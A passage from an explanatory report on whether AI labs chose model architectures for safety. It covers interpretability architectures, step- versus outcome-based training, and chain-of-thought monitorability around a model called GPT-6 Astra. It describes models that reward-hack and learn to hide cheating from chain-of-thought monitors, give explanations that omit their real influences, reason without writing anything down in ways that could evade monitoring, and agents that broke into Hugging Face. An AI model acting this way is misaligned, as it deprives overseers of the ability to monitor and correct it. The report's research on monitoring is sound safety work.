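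But neural network research was still active in 2004. DARPA had begun funding it under Schwartz. In the 1990s Carnegie Mellon's Navlab-II, a DARPA-funded successor to the cancelled army vehicle, used neural networks to drive on a highway at up to 62 miles an hour. Lush and Torch, two of the software packages that Hooker credits with making neural networks easier to build, date from 2002. One of the earliest papers on running neural networks on GPUs came from South Korea in 2004, too soon for CIFAR's new programme to have prompted it.

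A Swiss group trained deep networks on GPUs to recognise images in 2010 and 2011, before Hinton's team won the contest. This is weaker evidence of an independent revival, because by then the Swiss researchers could read several years of work by CIFAR's members. Still, several things the revival needed came from outside CIFAR. Demand for games would have kept GPUs improving, and the ImageNet images came from a separate project at Princeton and Stanford.

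The field would probably have revived without CIFAR's programme, though perhaps some years later and centred somewhere other than Toronto and Montreal. If so, CIFAR changed the timing of the paradigm and who led it, but not which paradigm won. This is a guess, and much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in the answer. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, observes that AI insiders have written most histories of the field. Strategic Computing has had more independent scrutiny, although DARPA commissioned Roland and Shiman's study, never gave them full access to its records, and withdrew its funding before they finished.

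### What a funder can learn from three cases

Money was enough to get a new kind of system built, but not to get other people to use it. Anyone backing a safer AI design, including the governments that now fund such research, could check early whether the design runs well on the chips and software that developers already have. ICOT addressed this compatibility problem only after its main budget was gone.

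The history of neural networks also suggests that timing can matter more than the size of a grant. DARPA gave the field some support in the late 1980s, as did CIFAR in 2004, but only CIFAR's came shortly before a breakthrough. The obvious difference is the arrival of cheap parallel chips, although the researchers and the sums involved were different too. A funder in 2004 could not easily have known that GPUs would be decisive.

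Some spending was still useful when the main project failed. About 30 researchers from the Fifth Generation project moved to major universities. DARPA's MOSIS service, which manufactured chips designed by university researchers, helped people whatever kind of computer they favoured. Support for a single company was riskier. Some observers thought DARPA's money had sheltered Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, from the market for too long, and the company eventually stopped making computers.

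The least safe lesson to draw from this history, though the most tempting, is that small programmes led by believers do better than large ones led by governments. Suppose that fifty small institutes had each backed a different unfashionable idea in 2004. The one that picked neural networks would be famous today even if its money had made no difference, and hardly anyone would remember the other forty-nine. Billion-dollar failures are harder to forget, although Roland and Shiman say that DARPA tried to conceal its own. The cases people remember are therefore likely to be large failures and small successes, whatever the true success rates are.

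## Company records: whether safety-focused labs chose architectures for safety

AI companies choose their own designs, while a ministry or research institute has to persuade someone else to adopt one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all employ safety researchers, and some of them have built models to be easier to understand. OpenAI has also given a safety reason for an important feature of its training. But none of the three appears to have said in a public document that it chose a frontier model's architecture because the model would be easier to align.

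### Anthropic's case for working on the leading design

People worried about AI risk founded Anthropic. *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an early statement of the company's strategy, argues for studying whatever kind of model is at the frontier. It says that large models differ in kind from small ones, and that the most serious dangers may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also need capable models. In debate, for example, models argue against each other to help a human judge find mistakes, which works only if they argue well. Researchers also need to learn how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only work on large models will produce compelling evidence of the danger.

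These arguments support building large models, but they don't favor transformers in particular. A safety-minded company could in principle build a large model of another kind, but if it has to stay near the frontier, it can't easily accept a design that is much less capable. Anthropic also doubted that anyone could judge the safety of future systems in advance, which is close to rejecting the premise about foresight in differential technological development. It still wanted to "differentially accelerate" safety work. The two positions are consistent if the aim is to speed up methods that will work on whichever design becomes dominant.

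In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says the company's theory of change is still to build carefully and publish its safety methods so that other companies adopt them, partly to compete for staff. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually take more interest in it. Amodei also says this approach works best for the leading company. Anthropic would therefore lose influence as well as sales if it chose a safer but less capable architecture, whereas a safer one that was just as capable would be an excellent example for others to copy. Amodei says that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they will hold it back, but does not mention the choice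 of architecture.

The closest thing to an alignment motive for choosing a paradigm appears in a footnote to Anthropic's 2023 statement. Several of Anthropic's founders had led the training of GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020. According to the footnote, they did this partly to move towards AIs that could read and write, because they expected human values to be easier to teach and study in such systems. This was a choice of paradigm in a broad sense, since OpenAI had also been scaling up robotics and systems that learn by playing against themselves.

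If this motive was decisive, it was one of the most important safety decisions in the history of AI. But Anthropic published the footnote about three years after the event, and the footnote justifies the expense by scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size and data. *An Alien Mind*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), explains the company's direction mainly by computing power. Around 2017, OpenAI's researchers saw consistent returns to scale in several projects and began to concentrate on the few directions that scaled best. Both accounts could be true. Either way, the decision probably affected only when large language models were built, because other companies were building them too. Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters a few months before GPT-3.

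### Softmax linear units

Anthropic's clearest experiment with a more understandable architecture came from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's calculations. One obstacle is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a vision model may respond to cats' heads, cats' paws and the fronts of cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons. Concepts can then interfere with each other, but this is rare because few are active at once.

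Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage this by changing the activation function, the rule that converts a neuron's input into its output. The usual rule treats each neuron separately, but theirs makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

The softmax function converts a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each input by its fraction turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept that activates one neuron strongly, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training therefore favors giving important concepts their own neurons.

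On its own, the change made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues removed this penalty by adding layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. At sizes up to 50 billion parameters, the modified models then performed as well as ordinary ones within 5% of their size, and training was less than 1% slower.

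To test interpretability, some of the researchers examined 600 neurons from modified and ordinary models of five sizes, without knowing which kind of model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each, reading passages that activated it strongly. They counted a neuron as interpretable if one idea explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, the new function raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%.

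In the largest model, which had 64 layers, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, the difference is about five neurons, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which people can't recognise in two minutes, but they don't know if this is why. They also tested a 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but the ordinary activation function. It scored about halfway between the other two, so the new function probably wasn't responsible for the whole gain.

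The normalisation that restored performance may also have undone part of the benefit. If the new function shrinks a concept spread over many neurons, normalisation can enlarge it again. One of the researchers checked about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to represent the words "left" and "right". After normalisation, many more of its weak activations had nothing to do with either word. The check was informal and not blinded, but the result is what one would expect if the network encoded some concepts in small activations. Someone who looked only at the easily interpreted neurons could then wrongly conclude that they understood the whole layer. The true performance penalty for removing superposition may therefore be nearer the original 30–50%.

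Elhage and colleagues hoped to find and advocate for architectures that were easy to understand. They thought companies would be reluctant to accept even a small loss in performance, since training an equally good model could then cost millions of dollars more. They later added a note to the paper saying they had become more pessimistic about their test for such architectures. A neuron can have a clear meaning when it is strongly active and several meanings when it isn't, so the test was probably a poor guide for choosing architectures.

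Anthropic's researchers went on to study superposition directly, then turned to dictionary learning, in which a second network breaks down an existing model's activity into features, each a pattern across many neurons. This method doesn't require a company to change its architecture, so nobody has to be persuaded to accept a worse-performing model. But if it works well enough on the architecture a company already has, the company has less reason to choose one for interpretability.

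### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI were not satisfied with this approach. Methods that look for features in ordinary models produce explanations that partly reflect the researchers' chosen abstractions, according to Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They tried a more drastic change to the model itself, forcing nearly all its weights to be zero. Each neuron then connects to a few dozen others at most instead of thousands. (A mixture of experts is different, because almost none of its weights are zero.)

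They trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand survived. They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they deleted as much of the network as they could without performance falling below a set level. The remaining part was the task's "circuit". These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that were equally good at predicting code.

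The quotation-mark circuit has only 12 components and nine connections, so it can be described in full. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. Several layers later, an attention mechanism copies the mark's type so that the model can close the quotation with the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues also worked out how a model keeps track of nested brackets. The model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Long lists did cause mistakes, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than the two-minute test of softmax linear units, because the explanation correctly predicted a failure the researchers hadn't yet seen.

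However, each circuit took a researcher about a day of work, and the researchers had picked tasks that looked simple. Some components still had several functions. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. This is further evidence that sparsity helps, but it's still unclear whether the method would work on much larger models, where tasks may be too complicated for any simple description.

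Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost at least $10 billion. Some of the inefficiency is avoidable, but Gao and colleagues don't expect this kind of sparsity ever to approach the efficiency of ordinary networks, and they judge it infeasible to train frontier models this way. Part of the difficulty resembles Hooker's hardware lottery, because today's AI chips are built to multiply full grids of numbers and run little faster when zeros are scattered through them. A norm or a modest subsidy could not make up for a cost this large.

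So Gao and colleagues propose using sparse models mainly as research tools. They might build a series of sparse models, up to the ability of GPT-3, hoping that the same types of circuit occur in frontier models. They have also trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal states. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and used a bridge to make the matching change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (OpenAI, 2025) describes two ways around the inefficiency of training sparse models. One is to extract sparse circuits from ordinary models. The other is to find more efficient ways to train interpretable models, which, unlike the first, would change the kind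 of AI that companies build.

### Rewarding steps or rewarding answers

The more important disagreement inside companies has been about how to train models. Suppose a model solves a mathematics problem in ten written steps. A developer can reward the model only for reaching the right answer (outcome-based training), or have a person or another model judge every step (process-based training).

Around 2022 and 2023, many safety researchers favoured judging each step a model took. Anthropic thought this might be the most promising path to safe and transparent systems up to and somewhat beyond human level. A model would have to justify each step to people, so they would still understand what it was doing. It would get no reward for succeeding by methods they couldn't understand. Overseers could also penalise deception or resource-grabbing when it happened, even if it helped the model reach its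 goal.

Some early experiments supported this view. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to choose the best of many candidate solutions to mathematics problems. A model trained on judgements of individual steps chose a correct solution for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for one trained on final answers. The researchers called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method they considered safer also performed better. But the method required about 800,000 human judgements, and they tested it only for choosing between solutions, not for training the model that wrote them.

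Others at OpenAI preferred outcome-based training, also on safety grounds. They worried that a model rewarded for good-looking reasoning would learn to produce it regardless of what the model was really doing. If developers reward only the result, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought, so an overseer can learn something by reading it. Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results with reasoning models to mid-2023, within months of Lightman and colleagues' paper. The company has since tried to follow a rule against supervising the reasoning itself.

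These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a "step" can be an action or a thought. A developer could have overseers approve each action an agent takes without scoring its private reasoning. *MONA* (Farquhar et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, tested a version of this in which an agent is rewarded only for an action's immediate results and an overseer's judgement of it. Because later consequences earn no reward, the agent has no incentive to pursue multi-step schemes, but this can also keep it from finding good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise.

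OpenAI trained its reasoning models on outcomes, and there is some evidence from the time that safety affected how it did so. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, it hid the raw chain of thought from users. Pachocki says it did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it. OpenAI's 2024 announcement also mentioned both monitoring and competitive advantage, so Pachocki did not invent the safety reason afterwards. It is harder to verify which reason mattered more.

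Labs probably chose outcome-based training for practical reasons rather than for safety. A computer can check millions of mathematical answers or run tests on millions of programs, while judging every step of the reasoning is slow and expensive. The Chinese company DeepSeek also used outcome rewards for the reasoning in its R1 model, released in January 2025. It had tried judging steps but found them hard to define and assess, and a model can learn to exploit an automated judge. OpenAI's concern for safety may have affected the narrower decision to leave the reasoning unscored. Without that concern, the company could have trained its models to stop writing embarrassing thoughts.

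It is also unclear how much support process-based training ever had. One Google DeepMind researcher later guessed that only five to ten of the company's thousands of employees had been keen on it for safety reasons. OpenAI researchers made a safety case for each method in the same year, so OpenAI could have justified whichever one it adopted on safety grounds. A safety justification is therefore weak evidence that safety determined its choice.

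The readable reasoning that OpenAI wanted to protect was partly an accident. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak (2025) said the field had been lucky. At the start of the deep learning era, people expected agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors that nobody could read, but transformers turned out to need written language for hard problems. That helps safety researchers, but it isn't evidence that anyone chose transformers because their reasoning would be readable.

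Choosing outcome-based training also hasn't guaranteed that OpenAI can rely on what its models write. Pachocki says the company is gradually becoming less able to do so. Reasoning is increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI does have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

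### What companies disclose about their designs

The best-documented case of safety affecting a frontier architecture may be GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI adopted looped layers for efficiency but says it limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *The Information* revealed the looping before the model's release, and OpenAI's researchers explained the limit while defending the company against criticism. Kahn reported that Pachocki promised to give further details later. Outsiders don't know what other designs OpenAI considered or how much performance it gave up, so they can't tell how much safety changed the result.

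In its *Safety overview*, OpenAI (2026) attributes Astra's improved alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to grading in reinforcement learning, and doesn't discuss architecture. OpenAI does accept a "significant compute cost" for safety, but that cost comes from monitoring the finished model for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools.

Some secrecy is motivated by safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally doesn't publish research that makes models more capable or efficient, because it doesn't want to speed up the field. That would often include new architectures. The policy may well be sensible, but it also prevents outsiders from finding out whether safety influenced Anthropic's designs. For Google DeepMind, the available evidence is advice from its researchers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding recurrent architectures to keep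 reasoning readable, but their advice doesn't establish why the company chose the architecture of any Gemini model.

If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind had chosen its basic architecture for safety, it would probably have said so by now. The announcement would have earned the company a good deal of credit, and it could have made it without revealing how the model works. OpenAI gave safety reasons for hiding o1's reasoning and limiting Astra's looping. It is more likely that the companies used transformers because transformers worked best, and that safety researchers then had to make the most of them.

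### Organisations founded to build something different

LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025, chose its design to fit a safety argument. Bengio and colleagues had set out the design a few months earlier in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They argue that the main danger comes from combining great intelligence with goals and the ability to act on them. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain what it observed, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect its uncertainty.

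This easily passes the tests of order and motive, because the safety argument came before the system and is the reason for building it. It is much less clear that it can influence the leading developers. Customers want agents that do things for them, and somebody could turn a very good question-answering system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues also propose a use that wouldn't require companies to give up agents. A Scientist AI would estimate the probability that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the probability was too high. In Sandbrink and colleagues' terms, that would make it a safety technology rather than a substitute. To adopt it, a company would only have to pay to run a second model, although that model would need to foresee the consequences of the agent's actions about as well as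 the agent itself.

Safe Superintelligence has a less specific rationale. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. In their launch statement, they said the company would have a single product, a safe superintelligence, and would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. They also said its business model would protect it from short-term commercial pressure. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that current models generalise far worse than people and that the company was pursuing a different technical approach.

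The statement explains why the founders wanted a different kind of company, but not why any particular architecture would be safer. Freedom from product deadlines could help researchers develop a design that takes years to become competitive, but it could equally help them build a more capable system that is no easier to align. The founders' promise to keep safety ahead doesn't specify how they would tell these outcomes apart.

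## A current test: keeping models' reasoning in readable text

Many safety researchers at the leading companies now want to keep models' reasoning readable, though the companies didn't choose transformers for that reason. Since 2025 these researchers have promoted two norms: developers shouldn't train models to make their written reasoning look good, and they should avoid architectures that let models do most of their thinking without writing it down. The second norm faced its first serious test in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

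### Why a transformer has to write things down

A transformer can pass results from its top layer back to its bottom layer only by writing them as tokens. If a problem takes more sequential steps than one pass through the layers allows, the model has to solve it in stages, using its own text as working memory.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a July 2025 paper by researchers from several companies, distinguishes this need to think in text from a tendency to do so. An overseer can rely more on the need, because further training could remove the tendency, or a model might suppress it on learning that someone is reading.

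A model that needs written reasoning to complete a hard task must put some of its reasoning in the text, but it might leave out the incriminating part. Some dangerous actions also take very little reasoning. People can understand the text only because models learn to imitate human writing in pretraining, and enough reinforcement learning afterwards might make it less like ordinary language.

### Measuring the room for hidden reasoning

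To calculate opaque serial depth, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a model as a circuit of simple operations, each with at most two inputs. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because the circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the totals. Adding 1,024 numbers takes ten steps. Attention adds up contributions from all the earlier tokens, so a transformer's depth grows with the logarithm of the text's length. They then mark every point where the model produces something a person can read. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that avoids all these points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that produces the same outputs. Nobody can search through every possible circuit, so published figures are upper bounds.

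Counting layers gives a good approximation of depth. An ordinary transformer with 100 layers has a depth of about 100, however much it writes, because every token it writes is readable. Recurrent depth, or looping, means running some layers again before the model picks a token. If the model repeats 50 of its 100 layers once, its depth rises to 150. A model built for full latent reasoning feeds its final internal state back into the first layer instead of a token. If a 100-layer model does this for 1,000 steps, its depth is about 100,000.

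Redwood Research gives a rule for converting layers into circuit steps. In a standard transformer with internal vectors of width *D* and a text of *T* tokens, each layer adds roughly

4 log₂ *D* + log₂ *T* + 17

steps, with each logarithm rounded up. For a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, that is 86 steps per layer.

| Design | Depth in layers | Depth in circuit steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100 layers, run once per token | 100 | 8,600 |
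| The same, with 50 layers repeated once | 150 | 12,900 |
| 100 layers, with internal states passed across 1,000 steps | 100,000 | 8,600,000 |

The looped model in this example would still be within the normal range. Redwood Research found no open-weight model that reasons in ordinary text and has a depth above 17,000. Looping doesn't have to add depth, since a developer could replace a 120-layer model with 60 layers run twice. The concern is that a developer who has built a looped model can easily add more loops.

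The figure for the looped model also assumes that hidden results can't pass from a late stage of one token to an early stage of the next. Transformers store internal states for the tokens they have processed. In an ordinary transformer, each layer's attention reads only the stored states from its own level, so information never moves down to earlier layers. But a looped model might save memory by storing only the latest pass through the repeated layers. Its first pass for a new token could then read results from the second pass for the previous token. In the example, each new token could add about 50 layers to the hidden chain, so the depth would reach about 50,000 after 1,000 tokens, and the text written along the way could be filler. A model that keeps unreadable notes between conversations is even harder to assess, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues found no limit on its depth based on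 the number of layers and the length of the text.

Depth measures how much hidden reasoning an architecture allows, not how much a model does. Redwood Research counts text as readable if the model first learned to write natural language, still uses ordinary tokens, and hasn't been rebuilt to use them as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't change depth, even if it makes the text illegible. An assessor can therefore calculate depth before training starts, but a model can become much harder to monitor while its depth stays the same.

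### Two norms

The norm against training the reasoning rests on experiments that OpenAI published in March 2025. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. They had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read the chain of thought of a stronger one as it worked on coding problems. GPT-4o could catch far more cheating this way than by looking only at the stronger model's actions and answers. They then tried penalising the stronger model for thinking about cheating. Light pressure helped, but under heavy pressure the model learned to keep cheating without mentioning it in its chain of thought.

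Anyone who judged such a model only by its chain of thought would think the penalty had worked. A developer can also break this norm by accident, as Anthropic disclosed it had done when it put pressure on its models' reasoning.

The norm about architecture dates mainly from the joint paper. About 40 people wrote it, including researchers at OpenAI (among them Pachocki, its chief scientist), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. They wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't commit their employers to anything. They asked developers to create tests of how well models' reasoning can be monitored, publish the results in system cards (companies' reports on a model's abilities and risks), and consider the results when deciding what to train and release. If a new architecture's reasoning couldn't be monitored, its developer might consider whether to go ahead and, if it released the model,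 explain the decision in the system card.

This falls well short of a ban. The paper gives an example in which a developer could reasonably accept less monitorability because judging a model's reasoning step by step had greatly improved its alignment. It also warns that a firm promise to protect today's chain of thought could rule out better safety methods.

In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum stated the preference about architecture more explicitly. Its brief, also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommends architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other methods of looking inside models provide similar insight. This again applies only "all else equal", and the brief says other considerations may override it. It calls the loss of monitoring a "significant con" of latent reasoning, but a company could agree and still decide that the benefits were larger.

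OpenAI made more definite promises about measurement. In December 2025 it introduced 13 monitorability evaluations and called on researchers across the industry to preserve monitorability for as long as possible. It later said it would include the results in the system cards of its future frontier reasoning models, as long as monitoring the chain of thought remained an important part of its safety strategy. It also added results for several older models. OpenAI also began to test how well models could control their own reasoning, for example by thinking only in lower-case letters when told to. A model that can't do this probably can't disguise its reasoning either. OpenAI found that its models had little of this control, which it considered reassuring, and described the test as an early warning.

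### What happened with Astra

On 1 September 2026 *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, citing an anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development. Hashim (2026) writes in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that the technique gets more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, but lets it do more thinking before it has to write anything down. "Neuralese" is researchers' nickname for reasoning in internal states that people can't read.

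The news drew immediate criticism. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that, if true, this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that it was "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had recently depended on chains of thought to work out why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Several experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

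Pachocki replied within about a day. He said the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He wanted to prevent a race into unmonitorable designs "kicked off by confused reporting". Hashim noted that Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence. But the reply made clear that Astra wasn't doing full latent reasoning, because that would have increased depth by far more than a factor of two.

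OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported "a substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's chain of thought. In the standard tests, a second model reads Astra's reasoning and tries to infer something about its behaviour, such as whether a hint influenced its answer. This worked less well than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. When Astra wrote at length, most of the gap disappeared, but in a few tests it still gave plausible explanations that left out what had really influenced it.

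Other results were better. Astra's actions alone revealed more than Sol's did, and OpenAI's production system monitors actions and reasoning together. OpenAI also found that Astra was more likely than Sol to respect security and safety restrictions, and gave this as its reason for releasing Astra. But some of the evidence comes from reading Astra's chain of thought, so that evidence is weaker than it would have been for Sol.

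The early warning sign had also appeared. When chains of thought were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed instructions about how to think 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

### How much Astra can do without writing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how hard a mathematics problem Astra could solve without writing out any reasoning. It expressed the result as a time horizon. A model with a 30-minute horizon solves about half of the problems that would take a skilled person 30 minutes. AISI estimated Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes, more than eight times the 3.6 minutes for Sol, the model before it.

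AISI warned that this figure might be too high, because Astra could have seen some of the problems in training. AISI also had limited time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent. It concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it escape monitoring, but it didn't test whether Astra could do so and made no claim about how easy Astra was to monitor overall.

A separate estimate makes it less likely that leaked mathematics problems explain the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks, including puzzles and questions that require a chain of look-ups. It put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. Earlier in 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the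 end of the decade. If their new estimate is right, Astra reached this level several years earlier than they predicted.

### What the architecture contributed

Looping may be part of the reason Astra is harder to monitor, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown this. Redwood Research says the cause of the decline in monitorability is unclear, and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly.

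OpenAI disagrees. In the system card, it says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes don't explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, and fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. But the statement about architecture covers only control. OpenAI also says that this control has risen together with the ability to solve problems without writing out the reasoning, and extra depth is an obvious way to improve that ability. Pachocki claimed more broadly that monitorability was declining for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that would let outsiders check either claim.

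Pachocki's "factor of two" is also hard to interpret. OpenAI has never said how many layers GPT-4 has. If the factor applies in both directions, Sol could have half of GPT-4's depth and Astra twice as much, which would make Astra four times as deep as Sol, the model it replaced. That is probably not the case, but his statement allows it. Pachocki also didn't say whether the figure covered a single token or a whole text, which matters a lot if Astra's loops share stored states.

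Even a doubling of depth is large by historical standards. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Redwood Research's researchers found that the depth of open-weight models had grown slowly over recent years, and Redwood considers a doubling equivalent to years of ordinary growth. Full latent reasoning, however, could multiply depth by a thousand. Whether Pachocki's figure is reassuring therefore depends on whether one is worried about Astra or about what might come after it.

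Without writing out its reasoning, Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks that need many steps in sequence. Extra depth should help with such tasks, but better training could also teach a model to make fuller use of the depth it already has. Companies other than OpenAI have reported difficulties too. Google DeepMind said that monitoring its frontier model Gemini 4 Argon was "more challenging compared to past models", according to Davies and Bearman, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful Claude models. If those models don't loop their layers, which outsiders can't confirm, monitorability can fall without looping. But neither company reported a jump in control like Astra's. Google found no increase in Argon once it allowed for the length of the reasoning, and Anthropic found a slight one in Claude Mythos 5.1.

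OpenAI could learn more by training two smaller models that differed only in whether they looped, then comparing what each could do without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests a cheaper check. Models usually get better at working without a chain of thought as they get better overall. If a new architecture improves that ability much more than is usual for the same overall improvement, it has probably made more room for hidden reasoning.

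### Proposals and duties to disclose

Redwood Research published that proposal on 10 September, a week after Astra's release. Besides verified reports of depth, Redwood asks each company to publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence would persuade it that one of them was safe, and how it would trade performance against monitorability. The request covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes. Including prototypes matters because a company loses less by abandoning a design before it has built a product around it.

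Outside evaluators could interview employees instead of inspecting the architecture itself, and employees would also have a way to report false statements. This would be weaker than inspection, but companies are more likely to accept it. Measuring depth also misses some risks. Agents that exchange internal states instead of messages could communicate in ways nobody can read, even if their depth hardly increases, so Redwood Research asks companies to disclose such exchanges separately.

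Davies and Bearman's audit, an early version of which appeared at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, examined what companies already publish. It proposes five things to disclose:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model is doing
- how often harmful behaviour gets past the monitor
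- how much the chain of thought helps, compared with watching actions alone

None of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, but at least one of them has reported each of the five. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders can't easily rank them. In the July version of their audit, Davies and Bearman asked only for access to the reasoning. After Astra, they also asked for details of the architecture. This was a sensible change, since a chain of thought can look complete even when much of the reasoning happens elsewhere.

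According to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must already send a Model Report to the EU's AI Office by the time they put a model on the market. The report covers the company's evaluations and safety measures, and includes reports from external evaluators. It must also contain five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can judge the results. OpenAI has signed the full code.

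TNW presents this as turning the joint paper's request into a formal filing. That is true of evaluation results, but the duty TNW describes only requires reporting and does not limit hidden reasoning. The filing also goes to a regulator, so competitors would not learn from it whether OpenAI is holding back from hidden reasoning unless the AI Office or OpenAI published the relevant parts.

Other companies have made few specific promises. Davies and Bearman quote Anthropic as saying it would "generally seek" to tell external evaluators about an architecture if this was highly relevant to a risk assessment, although it worries about leaks. Google DeepMind says it may give evaluators access to raw reasoning when there is a proportionate need. Both statements concern what evaluators may see, and by early December 2026 neither company appeared to have publicly committed to a maximum depth or ruled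 out recurrence. OpenAI had published no figure of its own beyond the comparison with GPT-4.

### Did the norm work?

On the pessimistic reading, the norm failed its first serious test. OpenAI researchers helped write it, but to gain efficiency the company then adopted a technique that moves in the direction the norm discourages. OpenAI found that monitorability had fallen and released the model anyway. One would expect this from the coordination problem between companies, in which each gains by using a more efficient design while the others hold back.

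The other reading is that the norm limited how far OpenAI went. Its researchers say they kept the amount of looping low so that the reasoning would remain readable. No leading developer has confirmed using full latent reasoning in a frontier model. OpenAI also published detailed evidence that its product had become harder to monitor, which companies don't usually volunteer.

The disclosure is the stronger part of this second argument, although the public alarm had little to do with most of it. OpenAI couldn't have run all those evaluations, and had AISI run others, in the two days between the news report and the system card. It had promised months earlier to publish such results, and it kept the promise when the results were bad. The alarm did produce the comparison with GPT-4, but only after a leak. So the norm of reporting test results worked fairly well, but outsiders learned about the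 architecture change from a newspaper.

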